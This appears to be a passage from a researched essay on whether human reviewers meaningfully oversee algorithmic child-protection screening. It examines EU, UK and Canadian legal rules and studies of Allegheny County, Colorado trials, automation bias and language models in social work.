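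An example closer to child protection is software that assesses applications for healthcare to decide which ones need an in-depth examination, while a case handler decides whether to forward them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies this software as high-risk too, because its preliminary assessment is a decisive step towards getting care. If the Act's list of high-risk uses covers referral screening, which is still unsettled, the agency's software would be high-risk in both January and October. After December 2027, the October review, unlike the January one, would probably also breach the agency's duty to give overseers adequate support.

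### A referral that stays at the bottom of the queue

Design D seems the safest, because a human makes every decision to accept or close a referral. Whether this is true in practice depends on how many referrals staff can read. Suppose the agency is open 250 days a year:

referrals arriving each day = 10,000 ÷ 250 = 40

referrals read in a year = 38 × 250 = 9,500

referrals still unread after a year = 10,000 − 9,500 = 500

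If staff read referrals in order of arrival, this small shortage would delay everyone a little, and by the end of the year a new referral would wait about 13 working days (500 ÷ 38). If staff always read the highest scores first, most families would hardly wait, and nearly all the delay would fall on the lowest-scored 5%. About 40 new referrals arrive each morning, and most go ahead of Maya's. If hers is in that 5%, it could stay unread all year while the database still listed it as "awaiting review".

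Maya is waiting because of the ranking alone, without any human having decided that she should. After several weeks, the wait is hard to distinguish from an automatic closure, and a social worker who reads the file in March cannot undo a wait that began in November. A court in the EU could treat the ranking as a decision, given how broadly the Court of Justice interpreted that word in *SCHUFA*. The ICO's hospital triage example suggests the same result in England.

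It is unclear how long the delay must be to count as significant. A few hours would rarely matter, but even one day could be serious for a child with an unexplained injury. In England, statutory guidance expects agencies to decide on the next step within one working day. If staff met that deadline for every referral, the ranking would only change the order in which they handled referrals within a day, and would probably not be a significant decision.

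In this example, the agency would need only another 125 hours of reading a year to meet the deadline, because it falls short by two referrals a day and each takes 15 minutes to read. It could also set the software to move every referral to the top of the queue before the deadline, but without the extra hours this would only make other children's referrals late.

Families may find a long wait harder to challenge than an automatic closure, which leaves a dated record. In Quebec, the agency must give notice when it informs the family of a decision, which may never happen while the referral is in the queue. A parent in Ontario can complain that a society gave no reasons for a decision, but the society could reply that it has not made one yet.

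Under the AI Act, software that ranks cases can be high-risk even if the resulting wait is short, as in the European Commission's home-care example. The Commission does not treat software as high-risk if it only identifies which official should assess an application. An agency would therefore take on much less legal risk by using a tool to send Maya's referral to the right local team than by using one to set how soon the team reads it.

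### The same designs in a federal department

Canada's federal directive would cover all four designs if a federal department screened reports in the same way and its decisions affected people's rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada excludes sorting by clear legal rules, so the directive would not cover a department that put reports about younger children first because a statute required it.

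At impact level III or IV, the department could not use design A or B, because a human must make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive describes level III decisions as often having ongoing effects that can be difficult to reverse, and level IV decisions as often having irreversible effects. Leaving a child in danger seems to fit either description, but the department's score on the questionnaire determines the level. If the screening system had a raw score of 95, for example, the department could close reports automatically only if it qualified for the 15% mitigation deduction.

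Design C would formally meet the requirement for a human decision. But at levels III and IV, the 2024 draft of the current rules also requires humans to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, which the October reviewers could hardly do in a minute. Design D is acceptable only if an officer eventually reads each report. The directive sets no deadline for this, so the department could comply and still leave Maya's report unread for months.

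At every level, the department would have to tell people about any available recourse. The 2023 version requires notice of the software only from level II, while the 2024 draft also requires it at level I. It is less clear whether Maya's family would get an individual explanation. From level II, the department must explain the refusal of a benefit or service, but the teacher made the report and the family did not ask for anything, so the department could argue that it refused them nothing by closing the report.

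## Evidence on whether human reviewers correct automated errors

The rules on human oversight assume that people can notice when a system is wrong and will then override it. Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, might lead a supervisor to close a referral because software gave it a low score, or to investigate a family only because the score was high. With algorithm aversion, people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if its advice is usually good. A high rate of disagreement with the software therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are correcting its errors.

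### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

The best-known evidence from child protection comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. EU, UK and Canadian law do not apply there, but researchers have been able to compare a software tool's output with staff decisions. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each referral from 1 to 20. Staff called screeners then decide whether the agency should investigate. The tool labelled the referrals with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal "mandatory", but screeners could still close them with a supervisor's approval.

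For some time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong information about some families, mainly by recording zero where the database held another value. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for a sample of 11,802 referrals and compared them with screeners' decisions.

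Screeners investigated 66% of the referrals that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, because more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

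De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Screeners heard the allegation, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also saw only a number. A list of the factors behind it might have discouraged them from checking the records. Because the researchers analysed past decisions, they could not test which of these conditions mattered. New staff who have always worked with a score might correct fewer errors.

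The study also defines errors narrowly, counting a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the model should have produced. If the model worked as designed but misjudged a family, the score counted as correct. The study excluded referrals that the law required the county to investigate, including those about bodily injury. Its findings are therefore more relevant to how screeners might treat Maya's hunger than to how they might treat her bruise.

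These results would help an agency in the EU show that it complied with the law. Screeners rejected about a third of the tool's strongest recommendations, whereas the lenders in *SCHUFA* followed a poor score in almost all cases. But the tool clearly influenced the screeners, because the investigation rate for referrals that met the "mandatory" threshold rose from 58% to 71% after its introduction. A court would still have to decide whether that influence was decisive, and averages cannot show that anyone properly considered a particular family's file.

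### Racial disparities with and without human discretion

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and concluded that the screeners had reduced the tool's racial disparities. The county then told them that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, and that children's ID numbers contained errors. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with data the county supplied.

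| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but the finding on accuracy did not. The tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. Accuracy here meant matching the outcomes that the tool was built to predict, and screeners may reasonably have had a different aim, such as responding to an immediate danger.

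The size of the 17.9-point gap also depends on the assumption that the tool, working alone, would have led to an investigation of every child with a "high" score, or 58% of all the children. Screeners investigated fewer children in both groups. The gap might have been different if the tool had been limited to the same number of investigations.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. It calls the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant to use the tool without human supervision. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. Before its introduction, referrals involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation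 than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk referrals, where it recommends an investigation by default. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

The table shows a much smaller change, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. The two teams studied different years, and Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals while the other team counted children.

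The conclusions are compatible, because screeners may have improved on what the tool would have done alone while the tool made their decisions more equal. The hypothetical comparison with the tool alone is still useful, because a legislature considering whether to allow fully automated decisions needs to know what the human adds. These results are more relevant to discrimination law, such as the UK equality duty in *Bridges*, than to whether human involvement was meaningful, because a screener could read every file carefully and still treat one group more harshly.

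### Trials with screening teams

The strongest evidence that staff and software can work well together comes from a randomised trial in another US county, in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on the trial, which involved 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each referral and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The score was not based on the current allegation. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

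Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. The teams did not investigate more families overall, nor did they simply investigate those with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through the family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The benefits were greatest in complex cases.

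Grimon and Mills's trial compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. It had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. Their conclusion that teams with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done by itself relies on statistical estimates, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's main result.

The Colorado tool was also reasonably informative. If one child later entered foster care and another did not, it gave the first child a higher score about 76% of the time. Staff might gain much less from models like those in the 2020 English trials, which missed four in five children at risk. Even in Colorado, the maximum score of 20 meant only a 48% predicted chance of removal, so staff would have been wrong to treat it as a certainty.

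A second randomised trial, also in the United States, produced broadly similar results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or enter foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities grew. The benefit came from supervisors acting on high scores, so the trial is stronger evidence that scores can help supervisors than that supervisors can correct errors in the scores.

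In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of recorded team discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The discussions covered 207 referrals, some of which came with a score. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral and looked at the score only after they had reached a first view. They welcomed scores that agreed with that view and ignored those in the middle of the range; one worker said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means."

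When a score differed from their view, the workers usually explained it away, suggesting that the software gave too much weight to old reports or could not account for a parent having recently stopped taking medication. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had planned to close a referral alleging sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they asked colleagues to follow up the new concerns.

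These teams were clearly not approving the software's decisions automatically. An agency with similar records could argue convincingly that its scores were not decisive. But Eiermann and colleagues did not check what later happened to the children, so we don't know how often the workers were right to disagree. Some of the workers' explanations for disagreeing were sound, since the score did leave out the current report. Others were guesses by people who admitted they had not read the training materials. The workers also knew researchers were recording them.

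The result of a review can also depend on the reviewer. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that senior staff at a child abuse hotline were far more likely to investigate than junior staff, even after accounting for the algorithm's score and other features of the case. Both groups might satisfy the legal test for meaningful involvement, but the chance of an investigation would depend on who was working when the call came in.

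### Professionals who knew the software could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in recruitment and lending rather than child welfare. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 528 people to do sums and play a game in which they could return borrowed money, then used the results to train software to predict how well an applicant would perform. A "generic" version of the software used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version ignored both characteristics.

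The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had the fair software, some had the generic software and some had none. Those with the generic software received a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

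The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and generic versions of the software, and did not follow either very closely. Even when the software gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this did not prevent discrimination. Professionals without software tended to favour women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men. The generic version also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair version did not reduce nationality bias.

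The participants knew about the defect and were free to disagree with the software, yet it still influenced them. This is a serious problem for rules that rely on a reviewer's powers and knowledge, because an employer could have meaningful human involvement and still discriminate unlawfully. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

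The experiment is less informative about real recruitment, where managers meet candidates and have to work with the people they hire. Most participants would also have earned more by following the software than by resisting it. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, which employers could provide.

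### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is common in experiments, but it varies with the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who often had no knowledge of the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The effect was much weaker, or absent, among experts doing work that resembled their real jobs. Experiments with online workers may therefore overstate automation bias among experienced social workers.

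But real jobs can create the same pressures. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues finds that people tend to rely on software more when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they have to account for their decisions. A social worker with one minute for each file may behave more like a hurried online worker than an expert.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. If a supervisor can close a referral with one click but has to write a paragraph to keep it open, the software's design favours closure, even though she has full authority to keep it open.

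Training may help reviewers reject wrong automated advice, but the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the advice was wrong on questions the researchers considered easy, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, and the public 18.2%. The researchers accounted for age, sex, earlier performance and experience with AI, but they did not randomly assign anyone to military training, so the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways.

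These experiments can help identify what a regulator should inspect, such as how long staff have to review a decision, whether correcting it takes more work than approving it, and what happens to employees who disagree. They cannot establish whether a particular agency complies with the law.

### Language models and social work

Reviewing a language model's output is often harder than checking a score, because the output can be fluent and mostly correct. It is also unclear whether a human reviewer's judgment is always better than the model's. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) compared 581 social workers with ChatGPT on predictive questions about 12 anonymised referrals. It measured accuracy with Brier scores, which penalise a prediction more heavily the further its stated probability is from what happened. According to the abstract, ChatGPT did better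 than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison suggests that a reviewer who has only the same written information as the software may not be able to improve on the software's answers. It does not mean that ChatGPT should decide what happens to Maya, because social workers in practice can telephone the teacher or visit the home, and the comparison did not involve reviewing ChatGPT's answers.

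Software also performs poorly on tasks that depend on professional context. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study conducted with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help trace the themes in a case over time but could not correctly identify which case notes related to the goals in a family's service plan. The models did worse as cases became more complex. As with AI summaries, a supervisor could miss an important note because the model had left it out.

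Accurate output matters even when a human remains in charge. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food benefits in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which caseworkers used a chatbot to answer factual questions. The chatbot helped when it was accurate. Neither this trial nor the other language model studies show how often social workers notice false statements in drafted records, which English authorities that use transcription tools most need to know.

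### What organisations report about their own checks

In a government survey of UK organisations that use AI, cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, 84% said they checked the outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no human oversight. These answers were self-reported, and nobody tested whether the checks caught mistakes. They also cover many uses that do not involve decisions about people. The ICO, however, sees evidence that organisations do not consistently provide meaningful human involvement.

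Its audits of AI recruitment tools raised more concrete concerns. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, and some inferred a candidate's gender or ethnicity from a name or application without a proper basis. The auditors also found gaps in testing for accuracy and bias. If a tool ranks candidates using a guess about their ethnicity, a recruiter who carefully reads the top 50 applications cannot correct this when she doesn't know about the guess and never sees the lower-ranked candidates.

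The audits are better evidence of compliance problems than the survey, because auditors examined the tools themselves. But employers may have used a defective tool in different ways, and recruiters might not exercise their own judgment even with a tool that had none of these defects.

### Whether agencies should have to prove that oversight works

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that legislators have relied on human reviewers without evidence that reviewers can do the job. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials should keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". In his view, most research shows that people are bad at judging algorithms and often override them in harmful ways. For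 example, police in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Some US judges detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing, and were harsher towards Black defendants than towards others with the same scores.

Green also argues that these rules make faulty tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision, and can then blame that employee when something goes wrong. He cites Allegheny County, which said its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their discretion.

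The county's confidence had some basis, as Green acknowledges, because screeners corrected many of the scores affected by the technical fault. The later trials also weaken his general claim that human discretion does not improve results. His criticism of laws that accept token reviewers now applies less, since the legal test under *SCHUFA* and the UK's 2025 Act depends on how much the human contributes. But his argument about legitimacy remains persuasive. Reviewers in Allegheny could correct faulty scores because they had independent information and experience, and a rule that merely requires a human to be present does not ensure that reviewers have either.

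Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify doing so, provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, let the public review the justification, and obtain approval. He does not conclude that governments should remove the human or ban all algorithms. Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case concerned, and cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for the EU AI Act to require tests of human oversight, while accepting that people do catch errors in some settings.

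A strict requirement for proof would have drawbacks. Small agencies may not be able to run a trial, and evidence from one county may not apply to another. Delay can also harm children if the tool would have helped, as it apparently did in Colorado. Social workers' unaided decisions have not been proven safe either. These are good reasons to let agencies begin with limited tests, but they do not justify assuming that a reviewer will catch the software's mistakes.

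An agency could start with old referrals whose outcomes it knows. Suppose it selects 60 in which a child needed help but the software gave a low score. It asks one group of social workers to decide with the scores visible, and a comparable group to decide without them:

children identified with the scores visible = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

children identified without the scores = 51 ÷ 60 = 85%

If the agency tested only the first group, it could report that its staff caught three-quarters of the software's errors. Comparison with the second group shows that the scores may have led staff to miss six children they would otherwise have found. The agency would also need to test referrals that the software scored correctly, because the scores might help staff find other children or avoid unnecessary investigations. It should repeat the test when the software, the workload or the staff change. None of the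 EU, UK or Canadian rules expressly requires this comparison before an agency uses a tool, but it would give the agency much better evidence of real human review than a written procedure would.
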